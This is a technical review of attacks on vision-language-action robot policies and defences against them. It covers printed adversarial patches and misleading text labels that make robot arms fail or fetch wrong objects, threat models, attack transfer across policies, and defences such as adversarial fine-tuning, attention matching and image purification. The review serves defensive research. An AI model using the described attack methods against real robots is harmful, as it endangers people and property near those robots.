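# Defending vision-language-action robot policies against adversarial patches and misleading scene text

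## What is being defended, and against what?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. Conventional robot software uses separate programs to find objects, plan a path and drive the motors, while a VLA policy uses a single network for everything. Engineers start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy can often handle objects and phrasings that no programmer provided for. The drawback of using a single network is that whatever the camera picks up can influence the motors directly, with no list of detected objects or planned path in between for another program to check.

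*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) showed that a small printed pattern in the camera's view could make a robot arm fail at tasks it could otherwise do. Other researchers have since reached similar results with other patterns and, on a different type of robot, with printed words alone.

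### From camera image to movement

Researchers in this area usually test OpenVLA, an open-source policy with seven billion parameters. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The policy sends each 224 × 224 pixel camera image to two vision encoders, networks that turn pixels into lists of numbers. SigLIP mainly captures what things are, DINOv2 captures spatial detail, and the policy joins their outputs. The encoders cut the image into small tiles and produce a separate list of numbers for each. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) gives 14 × 14 pixel tiles as its example of the most common method, and an image divided this way has 256 tiles.

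A small network called the projector then converts each tile's description into the format a language model uses for words. The language model (Llama 2, in this case) receives the picture as a long run of extra tokens alongside the instruction, roughly ten times as many as the instruction's own.

The language model continues this sequence as it would continue a sentence, but the tokens it produces encode movement. Seven tokens make up one action: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. A decoder turns the bin numbers back into distances and angles, and the arm moves. OpenVLA does this about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*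 (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives only the current image. It therefore cannot compare the scene with how it looked a moment ago.

Some newer policies still output actions as tokens but compress them. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one such method, FAST+, which packs robot actions into a few tokens. Other policies output continuous numbers instead, in some designs by refining random noise step by step into a movement. These policies usually emit an action chunk, which is several future actions at once. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, emits eight actions for a robot that executes 20 per second. One chunk therefore covers 0.4 seconds. FastWAM, a policy that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used to develop an attack in *One Patch, Many Policies*, emits 32.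 If the arm executes the whole chunk before the next query, a single corrupted image determines every action in it, and images recorded in the meantime can't correct the movement.

### How a wrong action changes the next image

Robot policies run in a closed loop. Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write it as two equations, which in words are:

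action now = policy(image now, instruction)

next state of the scene = physics(state now, action now)

The camera then photographs the new state and the first line runs again. This loop normally helps the robot, because a small slip shows up in the next image and the policy corrects it, but under attack the loop can make the robot perform worse.

Suppose a robot has to put a carrot on a plate. Its gripper is ten centimetres from the carrot and should move one centimetre forward at each step, but a pattern on the table makes each action also move it one centimetre to the left. After five steps the gripper is five centimetres off course, and the forearm may partly hide the carrot from the camera. The next image shows this accurately, and would still show it if someone removed the pattern. The training demonstrations mostly approached carrots head on, so the policy has learned little about recovering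 from this position. It may close the gripper on air, move it to the plate and open it, and each of those actions produces another image unlike the ones it learned from.

Wu and colleagues measured how quickly this happens by running OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with a pattern from EDPA in view. EDPA is an attack introduced by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. It disrupts the policy's internal representation of the image and that representation's match with the instruction. Wu and colleagues removed the pattern at set moments and let the policy continue for the time it had left. On the benchmark's long tasks, the policy still succeeded in 70.7% of episodes when they removed the pattern one chunk after it began to alter the actions, but in 36.2% when they removed it after five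 chunks, or two seconds.

The size of the errors does not seem to explain why the attacked movements were so hard to undo. Random errors of the same size left 89.9% of the episodes recoverable after two seconds, and errors of the same size that always pointed in one randomly chosen direction left 87.0%. Wu and colleagues do not know which property of the attacked movements is responsible. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because it ran out of steps, so the robot had mostly lost time and position. These results come from simulation, with one family of attack and a pattern pasted digitally into the image. Still, a defence that needed two seconds to find the pattern would have come too late for most episodes on these tasks.

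### A pattern and a word

An adversarial patch is a localized printed pattern, optimized so that a model that sees it produces wrong outputs. Its effect on the image is easy to write down:

attacked image = (1 − mask) × image + mask × patch

The mask is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and the formula multiplies pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.6 and the patch's brightness at that point would be 0.1, the formula gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.6 outside the patch, so the pixel doesn't change. Inside the patch it gives 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the patch's value replaces the original. The attacker has complete control, but only over the small area the patch covers. An older family of attacks adds faint noise to the whole image, which requires access to the camera's data, whereas a patch only requires a printer.

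A common patch size in experiments is 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 5% of the area. On a grid of 14-pixel tiles, such a patch touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 tiles. A patch this small can still matter because a language model mixes information from all its tokens and weights some more heavily than others. Xu and colleagues plotted those weights for OpenVLA with an EDPA patch in the corner of the image. The weights between the instruction's words and the image had shifted from the robot arm and the objects to the patch. Such maps are suggestive but do not prove what caused the wrong action.

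The formula also somewhat overstates the attacker's power, because a real sheet of paper tilts and shrinks in the image as the viewpoint changes, and the arm passes in front of it. Liu and colleagues simulated these effects with a 25-centimetre square patch lying on the table under an object. The patch lowered FastWAM's average success from 95.5% to between 32.5% and 35.3%, depending on the variant. A sheet with a random pattern lowered it to 62.3% in the same experiment, so more than half of the drop required no optimization. On a second policy, LaWAM, the random sheet lowered success by only about seven points. Without a random-pattern control, researchers therefore risk mistaking a policy's ordinary sensitivity to clutter for the effect of the attack, and a defence may look good only because it reduces that sensitivity.

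Readable text can mislead a robot because many vision encoders learned from captioned pictures, so they represent the written word "cup" and the sight of a cup in similar ways. A label can then outweigh the appearance of the object it is on or next to. The attacker doesn't need to optimize anything or have access to the model, and only has to make a reasonable guess about what someone will send the robot to fetch. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers with the requested object's name in simulated homes. The attack worked in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in many of them the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

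That percentage should not be applied to VLA policies. The robot was modular, with separate programs for perception and planning. Because its original object detector does not respond to writing, the researchers had also added an image-text model (CLIP) that could overrule the detector. Defenders of VLA policies still face the same difficulty. A filter that looks for strange, noisy textures is not designed to catch a neat label, and a robot that ignored all writing would be useless for fetching the right box of medicine.

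### What the attacker can do

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker it faces, and security researchers call the description of that attacker a threat model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a typical one for patches. The attacker can put a single patch somewhere in the robot's field of view, but cannot change the model's parameters, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. Within these limits the experiments differ on several points:

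- Where the attacker can place something. It may lie on the table, hang on a wall or sit under a particular object. In many simulations the patch stays at a fixed spot in the image, which no printed sheet would do in front of a moving camera.
- How large it is. Wang and colleagues tried patches from 3% to 10% of the image and found that larger ones made more tasks fail.
- Which cameras see it. Many robots have one fixed camera and another on the wrist, and the patch may appear in one view or, in the stronger attacks, in both.
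- What the attacker knows of the policy. This ranges from full access to the parameters, through the ability to send in images and observe the resulting actions, to no access whatever.
- What the attacker knows of the defence. A fixed attack uses a patch made against the undefended policy; an adaptive attack takes the defence into account, and is usually the harder test.

Needing to know the policy's internals used to be the attacker's main obstacle. Wang and colleagues' strongest attack, UADA, pushes the policy's actions away from the correct ones and requires access to all of the model's parameters. EDPA requires only the encoders' parameters. Wang and colleagues' patches raised the failure rate of LLaRA, a policy not used to make them, by at most about 15 percentage points. Attacks from 2026 transfer considerably better. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports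 a single patch that also works on policies whose architecture the attacker does not know, and one of the patches that Liu and colleagues made with FastWAM cut LaWAM's average success rate from 99% to 41.8%. Keeping a policy's parameters secret is probably still worthwhile, but it no longer looks like a sufficient defence on its own.

Attackers can also succeed after seeing only part of an episode. When Xiaofei Wang and colleagues limited the attacker to the first 40 frames, UADA succeeded in 46% to 62% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks, and an attack designed for this restriction succeeded in 72% to 90%.

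### Measuring attack and defence

Most of these numbers come from LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies the objects themselves, Goal varies what the robot has to do with them, and Long combines several actions into one task. Researchers commonly run each task 50 times, which gives 500 episodes per suite. An episode counts as a failure if the robot does not finish within a step limit, which Xiaofei Wang and colleagues set at 220 for Spatial and up to 520 for Long. These limits equal 11 to 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. The success rate is the percentage of episodes the robot completes in time, called "clean" success without an attack and "attacked" success with one.

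Attacked success is a crude measure because it shows how often a robot completes its task under attack but little about how dangerous its failures are. A robot that stands still and one that sweeps the crockery off the table both score zero.

On LIBERO, Wang and colleagues used UADA to raise OpenVLA's failure rate to 100% in all four suites. The average was 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. The errors in individual actions were smaller than the failure rate suggests, averaging 17.9% of the largest possible error in the three position values that the attack targeted. These errors presumably accumulated over successive actions and caused the failures. A patch they made from photographs of real scenes, using a differently trained version of OpenVLA, also produced 100% failure in the simulator.

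They then tested the attack on a real UR10e industrial arm with a single fixed webcam, running 100 trials of simple tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright. (The paper describes three tasks in the main text but lists four in the supplement.) The attack success rate was above 43%, counting only tasks that the policy could do without a patch. This is well below 100%, but it is the more worrying of the two figures because they had not adapted the patches any further for the physical trials and the arm moved erratically when the attack worked.

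OpenVLA may be an unusually soft target. Xu and colleagues tested EDPA on it and on two policies that also use a wrist camera, with a separate patch in each view. Averaging their results over the four suites and turning failures into successes gives the following:

| Policy | Clean success | Success with a random patch | Success with an EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
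| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

Xu and colleagues suspect that π0, which generates continuous actions, holds up best under attack because its training included wrist-camera images from the start, but the three policies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Their success rates under attack without a defence also differ widely, which matters when comparing defences. For example, a defence that raises success under attack to 50% would be a large improvement for OpenVLA but no improvement for π0.

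The recovery ratio corrects for this. It states what share of the lost success a defence wins back:

recovery ratio = (defended attacked success − undefended attacked success) / (clean success − undefended attacked success)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of clean episodes and 10% of attacked ones, and a defence raises success under attack to 50%. The ratio is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5, so the defence has recovered half of the loss. A ratio of 1 would mean full recovery, and a negative ratio would mean the defence reduced success under attack.

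The ratio remains 0.5 even if the same defence lowers clean success from 90% to 80%, so that drop should be reported separately. The ratio also becomes unstable when the attack is weak. If clean success is 90% and attacked success is 86%, an improvement of only two points gives a ratio of 0.5, yet a difference that small could easily arise by chance in experiments of the usual size. For example, in the study by Wu and colleagues, a continuous EDPA attack lowered success by an estimated 82 points over 100 episodes on LIBERO-Long, with a 95% confidence interval from 74 to 90.

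A defence can act at several points between the camera and the motors. It can find and alter the suspicious area of an image before the vision encoder processes it. It can also change the policy itself, for instance through further training on attacked images, so that a patch has little effect on the robot's actions. A separate check can run alongside the policy, comparing one camera with another or with proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its joint angles and gripper state, which a sticker cannot falsify. After the policy, a safety filter can block or change commands that would break a limit on speed, force or position. This filter works even if every earlier defence fails, but it cannot make the robot complete its task.

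## Can retraining teach the policy to ignore a patch?

A patch of the usual size leaves about 95% of the image untouched, so the camera still captures almost everything the robot needs. The policy fails because the patch changes the output of the vision encoder, which the language model uses to compute the robot's actions. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to prevent this. Before deployment, engineers run many attacked images through the encoder and adjust its parameters until its output is close to what it would have been without the patch. The robot then runs the same network with different parameter values, so the defence adds no delay between an image and the next action.

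### Matching attacked images to clean ones

Xu and colleagues published the version that later researchers use as a baseline, together with their EDPA attack. They retrain only the vision encoder and leave the language model and everything after it as they were. This is possible because the original encoder supplies the training target. If the retrained encoder's output stays close to what the original gave for clean images, the language model receives the kind of input it already works with. The training minimizes

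loss = α × ‖E(clean) − E₀(clean)‖² + (1 − α) × ‖E(attacked) − E₀(clean)‖²

Here E₀ is the original encoder, whose parameters stay fixed, E is the encoder being trained, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so both terms count equally.

Suppose an encoder described each image with only two numbers, and the original encoder E₀ gave (2, 1) for a clean image and (5, −3) for the same image with a patch. Before training, the first term is zero because E and E₀ are identical. The second is 3² + 4² = 25, so the loss is 12.5. After training, E might give (2.1, 0.9) for the clean image and (2.5, 0.5) for the attacked one. The two terms are then 0.02 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.26. The clean output has also shifted slightly, because the encoder uses the same parameters for both kinds of image. Training that improves results on attacked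 images can therefore reduce accuracy on clean ones.

The training patches come from EDPA itself. At each step, the program changes the patch slightly so that it disturbs the current encoder more, pastes it into recorded images, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss. Every 1,000 steps, it discards the patch and starts again from random noise, which prevents the encoder from adapting to one pattern. Over 50,000 steps, the encoder trains against about 50 patches, each at every stage from noise to a developed attack. The procedure needs recorded images and their instructions, but no recorded actions or robot.

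Xu and colleagues tested the result only on OpenVLA, which they chose because it had held up worst against EDPA, and only in simulation. Turning their failure rates into success rates gives:

| LIBERO suite | Clean, original | Clean, retrained | EDPA patch, original | EDPA patch, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0% | 41.4% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0% | 26.1% |
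| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Average | 74.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 34.2% |

The recovery ratio averages 0.46 but ranges from 0.71 on Spatial to 0.17 on Long. In long tasks, small errors have more time to build up, and the robot must succeed several times in a row. For example, if two stages each succeed 30% of the time, both succeed only 9% of the time.

With a patch of random noise, the original policy's average success fell to 53.3%, while the retrained policy's was 72.9%, almost its clean level. Retraining thus taught the encoder to ignore a random patch but only partly to ignore an optimized one. It also raised success under two attacks not used in the training, from 2.6% to 21.7% for UADA and from 2.6% to 38.6% for UPA, a related attack that pushes the arm's position off course.

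Xu and colleagues noticed that all their patches contained shapes resembling a robot arm. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm because it appears in nearly every training image taken from a fixed camera, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, fine-tuning on patches would repair a flaw from earlier training, and more varied training images might reduce that flaw in the first place.

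They also point out a flaw in the training data. The program pastes in the patch without using the objects' locations, so it sometimes covers an object that matters. The loss then trains the encoder to represent an object, such as a carrot, that is no longer visible. At best the encoder infers the object from its surroundings, and at worst it learns to represent objects without any evidence for them in the image.

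### Matching attention as well

The loss above treats every image tile equally. But a robot picking up a carrot depends mostly on the few tiles that show the carrot and the gripper, so an error there does more damage than a larger one in the background. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore brings the policy's attention into the training, meaning how much weight the language model gives each image tile when it produces an action. The paper introduces a patch attack, AGSD, that pulls attention onto the patch, and a defence, SARF, that trains the encoder to keep attention where it would be without the patch.

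SARF uses two copies of the policy. The teacher never changes and receives the clean image. The student starts out identical and receives the same image with a patch on it, and training alters only the student's vision encoder. The loss is a weighted sum of three differences between the two copies:

- Features, with weight 0.5. This is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's description of each tile. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths.
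- Attention, with weight 1.0. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher's and the student's attention from the action tokens to the image tiles. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common.
- Geometry, with weight 0.3. This compares how similar each pair of tiles is to one another in the teacher and in the student, and counts mainly the tiles that the instruction refers to.

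To illustrate the attention term, suppose three tiles show the gripper, the carrot and the patch. The teacher's attention to them is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the attacked student's is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The divergence between the two is 0.28. If training moves the student's attention to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.003.

The geometry term weights each pair of tiles by the square of the product of their relevance scores. A tile's score is the highest attention it gets from any word of the instruction in the teacher. Two tiles on the carrot with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a weight of (0.72)² = 0.52. If one tile scores 0.8 and the other, in the background, scores 0.2, the weight is (0.16)² = 0.026, about a twentieth as much. The term therefore penalizes the student little for describing the background differently from the teacher. Because the scores come from the teacher, which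 never receives the patch, the attacker cannot raise the patch's relevance.

With an AGSD patch covering 5% of the image, the undefended OpenVLA failed in every LIBERO episode. With SARF, its failure rate averaged 28.6%, even though Zhang, Yin and colleagues re-optimized the patch against the defended encoder. Failure on clean images barely changed, from 23.2% to 23.5%. This is a little surprising because the published loss, unlike the one used by Xu and colleagues, has no separate term for clean images. The features term probably preserves clean performance. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues removed it in a test on the Spatial suite, clean failure rose from 14.4% to 31.6%. Removing the attention term raised failure under attack from 17.0% to 87.5%, and removing the geometry term raised it to 35.8%. The attention term therefore contributes most to the defense, but training with it alone left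 54.4% of attacked episodes failing and also harmed clean performance.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, add a fourth term and call the result attention-protective fine-tuning (APFT). They had observed that once a patch captures the policy's attention, the attention tends to stay there for the rest of the episode. The new term therefore grows when the student's attention shifts differently from the teacher's between consecutive frames, over windows of four frames. OpenVLA still receives one image at a time when it runs, so the term cannot give it memory and can only influence how the encoder processes each image.

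APFT reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate in LIBERO from 100.0% to 25.9%, again with a re-optimized patch. That is close to the 23.3% failure rate on clean images. Without the new term, the rate under attack was 28.6%, the same as SARF's, so the gain from the term is modest. The Long suite improved the most over SARF, with failure dropping from 56.8% to 51.4%.

The experiments on a real arm used a PiPER tabletop manipulator and printed patches. Yin and Zhang report that success under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4% across 2,000 trials. The design shows how many of those trials bear on each number. There were five tasks and four conditions, with 100 trials for each combination, so every condition had 500 trials:

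| Condition | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no patch | 71.6% |
| Original policy, printed patch | 23.0% |
| Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning, printed patch | 40.6% |
| APFT, printed patch | 67.4% |

With 500 trials, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 44-point difference. The recovery ratio is 0.91. The experiment did not test the APFT policy without a patch, so APFT's effect on clean success on a real robot is unknown. The experiment also lacked a test with a randomly patterned printed sheet, so some of the fall from 71.6% to 23.0% may reflect the ordinary sensitivity to clutter that Liu and colleagues found in simulation.

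Zhang, Yin and colleagues got similar results with SARF on three tasks. It raised success under a printed patch from 23.0% to 65.0%, compared with 72.0% for the original policy without a patch. APFT averaged 69.0% on the same tasks, but with 300 trials per condition, its four-point lead over SARF could easily be due to chance.

The two studies should count as one body of evidence. Jinquan Zhang and Dongfu Yin co-wrote both, and the attack in *VLAGuard*, VASA, has nearly the same objective as AGSD, with an extra term that smooths the pattern for printing. Both papers report the same failure rates and error margins for the three undefended policies under these attacks. Both also report 87.5% for training without the attention term, although one gives it for the Spatial suite and the other, judging by the surrounding figures, for the average of all four suites. One paper probably reuses values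 from the other.

Yin and Zhang also appear to have misplaced some entries for the baseline defence. On Object and Long, several of the failure rates they report for it match those that Xu and colleagues list for a different attack. This distorts the comparison with the baseline but does not affect APFT's own figures.

### Carrying robustness over to other tasks

Engineers often specialize a VLA policy for a group of tasks, and each specialized policy needs its own 50,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hardening some policies could protect others that had never trained on attacked images. Jinquan Zhang and Dongfu Yin are again among the authors, so the paper does not independently confirm SARF or APFT. However, its main experiments use Xu and colleagues' simpler method, so they provide a useful check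 on that method by a second group.

They started with OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate policy for each LIBERO suite. They hardened the policies for Spatial and Object in the usual way and then subtracted the old encoder parameters from the new:

update = robust encoder parameters − original encoder parameters

The update is the amount by which hardening changed each of the encoder's parameters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added these changes to the corresponding parameters of the Goal policy's encoder and, separately, of the Long policy's encoder. This makes sense only because all four encoders have the same architecture and started from the same parameters, so corresponding parameters have comparable roles.

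The attacks targeted both cameras at once, with patches made against the undefended policies. The encoder update trained on Spatial alone raised success on Goal from 22.2% to 87.2% and on Long from 10.0% to 68.6%. With the update trained on Object, success was 80.0% on Goal and 60.6% on Long. Evidently, much of what the encoder learns from training against patches has little to do with the task.

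Averaging the two updates ought to combine their strengths, but it gave only 76.6% and 62.0%. The likely reason is geometrical. One can picture each update as an arrow with a length and a direction. Two arrows of length 10 at right angles to each other, (10, 0) and (0, 10), have the average (5, 5), whose length is only 7.1. In general, for two arrows of equal length r with cosine similarity c,

length of the average = r × √((1 + c) / 2)

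The Spatial and Object updates had a mean length of 10.600 and a cosine similarity of 0.0942, so they were almost at right angles. The formula gives an average of length 10.600 × √0.547 = 7.84, close to the measured 7.841. Averaging had therefore shortened the update by about a quarter, which weakened the defence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues multiplied every number in the average by 10.600 / 7.841 = 1.352, which restored the mean length of its sources without changing its direction. Each source then contributes at 1.352 / 2, or about two thirds, of its full strength.

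The stretched update raised success to 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long. Fine-tuning each policy on attacked images of its own tasks gave 96.2% and 85.2%, so the transferred defence came close to those results without using any such images.

The exact factor matters less than the derivation may suggest. A factor of 1.25 gave 91.8% and 74.6%, and a factor of 1.414 gave 93.6% and 76.2%. With 500 episodes per result, most of these differences could be due to chance. Adding the two updates at full strength, which corresponds to a factor of 2, reduced success under attack to 74.2% and 54.4%, and clean success on Long from 93.2% to 76.8%. If an encoder's parameters move too far from their original values, the language model can no longer use its output properly.

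Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenVLA and π0, each time with updates from the same type of policy. In the table, "own" means fine-tuning with attacked images of the tasks in question, and "transfer" means the stretched average from Spatial and Object:

| Policy and suite | Clean: original / own / transfer | EDPA patch: original / own / transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% / 77.2% / 74.4% | 0.0% / 60.4% / 59.2% |
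| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% / 51.0% / 52.2% | 0.0% / 27.6% / 27.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% / 96.4% / 97.2% | 22.2% / 96.2% / 95.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% / 92.6% / 92.4% | 10.0% / 85.2% / 79.4% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% / 92.2% / 92.8% | 49.6% / 89.4% / 89.8% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% / 78.6% / 75.8% | 32.8% / 72.6% / 71.4% |

(For π0, "own" is a single model that trained on attacked images from all four suites.)

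The starting policy seems to matter as much as the defence. After the same fine-tuning, OpenVLA-OFT scores 85.2% on Long and OpenVLA scores 27.6%, but much of that gap existed before any attack.

The OpenVLA rows also differ from Xu and colleagues' results for the same defence against the same attack. They reported 26.1% success on Goal and 8.8% on Long, compared with 60.4% and 27.6% here. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from the patches, the training or both. The SARF paper uses baseline values that match Xu and colleagues' own, and SARF beats them by 48.5 points on Goal and 37.2 on Long under an EDPA patch. Against the newer baseline, those leads shrink to 14.2 and 18.4 points. Attention matching still helps against this type of patch, but less than its first publication implied.

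Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested the transfer method on hardware, running π0 on the PiPER arm with a printed EDPA patch and four tasks, with 100 trials for each task and condition. For each task, they transferred updates from two of the other tasks. Success averaged 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. Fine-tuning on the task itself raised success with the patch to 48.5%, and the transferred defence raised it to 45.8%, a difference too small to mean much with 400 trials each. The recovery ratios are 0.59 and 0.53. In simulation, fine-tuning π0 gave recovery ratios of 0.90 on Goal and 0.83 on Long, so a good part of the protection was lost on a real table with changing viewpoints and lighting.

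Single updates from another task did even worse on the real arm, averaging 27.5%, only seven points above no defence. In simulation, the Spatial update alone had restored most of π0's performance. Combining updates seems to be a small improvement in LIBERO, but it accounted for more than two thirds of the benefit on hardware. LIBERO's suites share a simulated arm and a style of image, which may make robustness seem to transfer better than it does.

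These figures also can't show whether APFT, with 67.4% on the same model of arm, is the better defence, because the tasks only partly overlap and the patches came from different attacks.

### What it costs

For most policies, the loss in clean success is small. Xu and colleagues measured an average loss of about 1.5 points for OpenVLA. In the later experiments, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than one point with either method. The largest losses in the table above are 4.8 points for OpenVLA on Goal and 5.2 for π0 on Long, both with the transferred update. Fine-tuning π0 with attacked images from all suites lowered its clean success on Long from 81.0% to 78.6%, while transfer lowered it to 75.8%. A drop of five points is about the smallest that two sets of 500 episodes can distinguish from chance, so the true loss from transfer on Long could be rather smaller, or twice as large. Unstretched single updates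 caused larger losses, and the one from Spatial lowered π0's clean success on Long to 71.0%.

SARF and APFT report losses of only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured similarly small losses when they retested SARF for the transfer study, but they belong to the same group that reported the original SARF result.

All of these measurements used tasks the policies had already trained on. How well a policy copes with unfamiliar objects and rooms depends on the encoder, which the defence modifies. Yin and Zhang acknowledge that keeping the encoder close to the teacher's output might affect how well it handles unfamiliar environments or unusually shaped objects, but none of these studies measured this. The three experiments on the PiPER arm also left out a run of the defended policy without a patch, which would have been easy to add.

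Transfer also takes computation. It requires no training on the new task, but someone has to harden the source policies first, which takes 100,000 steps for two sources. A laboratory with ten specialized policies would need those 100,000 steps instead of the 500,000 required to harden all ten. With only two policies, it would save no steps because it would have to harden both as sources.

SARF uses the same amount of data as Xu and colleagues' method, but each training step presumably takes more compute. Xu and colleagues' loss needs only the encoder's output, while SARF also has to run the language model twice, once for the teacher and once for the student, to get the attention weights. SARF also needs a policy whose attention from actions to image is easy to identify. Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose OpenVLA for that reason and say that using policies that generate continuous actions would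 require searching for an equivalent pathway.

### Training on other disturbances

Other researchers train policies to withstand a wider range of problems, most of them accidental. Their methods are easy to mistake for patch defences because papers on both use the word "robustness".

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing retraining against a deliberate attacker. It simulates six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, confirms them on real robots, and retrains the policy on the resulting disturbances. These attacks interfere with the sensor itself. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the example of light patterns aimed at the camera, which corrupt the image before any software processes it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also lists the work separately from studies of physical patches. *Phantom Menace*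 reports that retraining made the policy more robust to such interference while preserving performance, but this result doesn't show whether retraining would help against a printed patch, which a working camera records faithfully.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 disturbances of the image, the surroundings, the instruction and the robot's own movements. The disturbances include blur, dead pixels, changed lighting and irrelevant objects, but no optimized patch. The training requires the policy to give the same actions when a disturbance leaves the meaning of the scene unchanged. Since there are too many disturbances to practise equally, an algorithm tracks which ones do the most harm and selects those more often, while still trying the others occasionally. Average success across all 17 rose by 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA.

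Guo, Wu and colleagues found that π0 tolerated fairly strong noise in its images, but noise in its actions amounting to 2.5% of the permitted range cut its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. They therefore also train the policy on worst-case errors in the actions, which they find by the same kind of optimization that produces patches. Since a patch does harm by causing wrong actions, this training might reduce the patch's effect, though they did not test that.

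In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) train the policy in two stages, rather than mixing clean and disturbed images in one stage as Xu and colleagues do. They argue that clean images train the policy to be sensitive to fine detail and disturbed images train it to ignore that detail, so mixing them pushes the parameters in opposite directions. The policy trains first on disturbances of growing severity, beginning with garbled instructions and moving on to degraded images, and then on clean data alone to regain its precision. Their benchmark has 28 types of disturbance, 12 in the text and 16 in the images, some of which they held out of training. On OpenVLA-OFT, success rose by 14.5 points for the disturbances used in training and by 13.8 for those held out. On π0, the gains were 16.5 and 5.6 points, so the improvement carried over much less to the held-out disturbances.

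The image disturbances used in training include patches that cover random parts of the picture, but no optimized patterns. An adversarial patch adds misleading information rather than just hiding part of the image, and Xu and colleagues' retrained OpenVLA coped far better with a random patch than with an EDPA patch of the same size. A final training stage on only clean images might also undo some of the policy's resistance to optimized patches, because nothing in that stage rewards the policy for keeping it.

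## Can a patch be removed before it affects the robot's actions?

Retraining requires access to the policy's parameters. Purification leaves the policy unchanged and instead uses a separate program to alter the suspicious part of each camera image before the policy receives it.

Removing patches from the image shifts the work from training to operation. The program has to finish before the robot can act, and it can fail by altering too much of the image or too little. For example, blacking out the carrot the robot needs is at least as bad for the task as leaving a patch beside it.

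### Compression and blur

The simplest defences put every image through the same filter, whether or not it contains a patch, and rely on that to disrupt the attack. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tried two such filters against their own attack, for which the attacker had only the first 30 frames of an episode. Under this attack, OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of LIBERO episodes without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression at quality 60, and 80.2% with a Gaussian blur of radius 2. The researchers apparently did not adapt the attack to the filters, which made this an easier test for the filters to pass.

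JPEG does so little because of what it discards. It rewrites each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, and rounds:

stored value = round(strength / step)

With a step of 10, compression divides a pattern's strength by 10 and rounds the result. A faint pattern of strength 4 becomes 0 and disappears. A pattern of strength 87 becomes 9, which the decoder turns back into 90. Compression can therefore remove faint noise spread over a whole image, but an attacker who controls every pixel of a patch can use contrasts far too strong to be rounded to zero.

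Blurring has the same problem. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* that blurring fades natural textures, while artificial patches tend to keep their edges and abrupt blocks of colour. A stronger blur would eventually remove those, but it would also remove the edges of the objects the robot has to grasp.

### Finding the patch in a photograph

Most programs that locate patches come from image recognition, where the aim is to detect people or objects in a photograph. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to work without any examples of patches. It relies on the fact that a patch comes from a different source than the rest of the image, so its content should be unrelated to its surroundings and its image quality may differ.

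To measure how closely neighbouring parts of an image are related, PAD slides a small window over it and compares each window with the ones above, below and on either side:

mutual information = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

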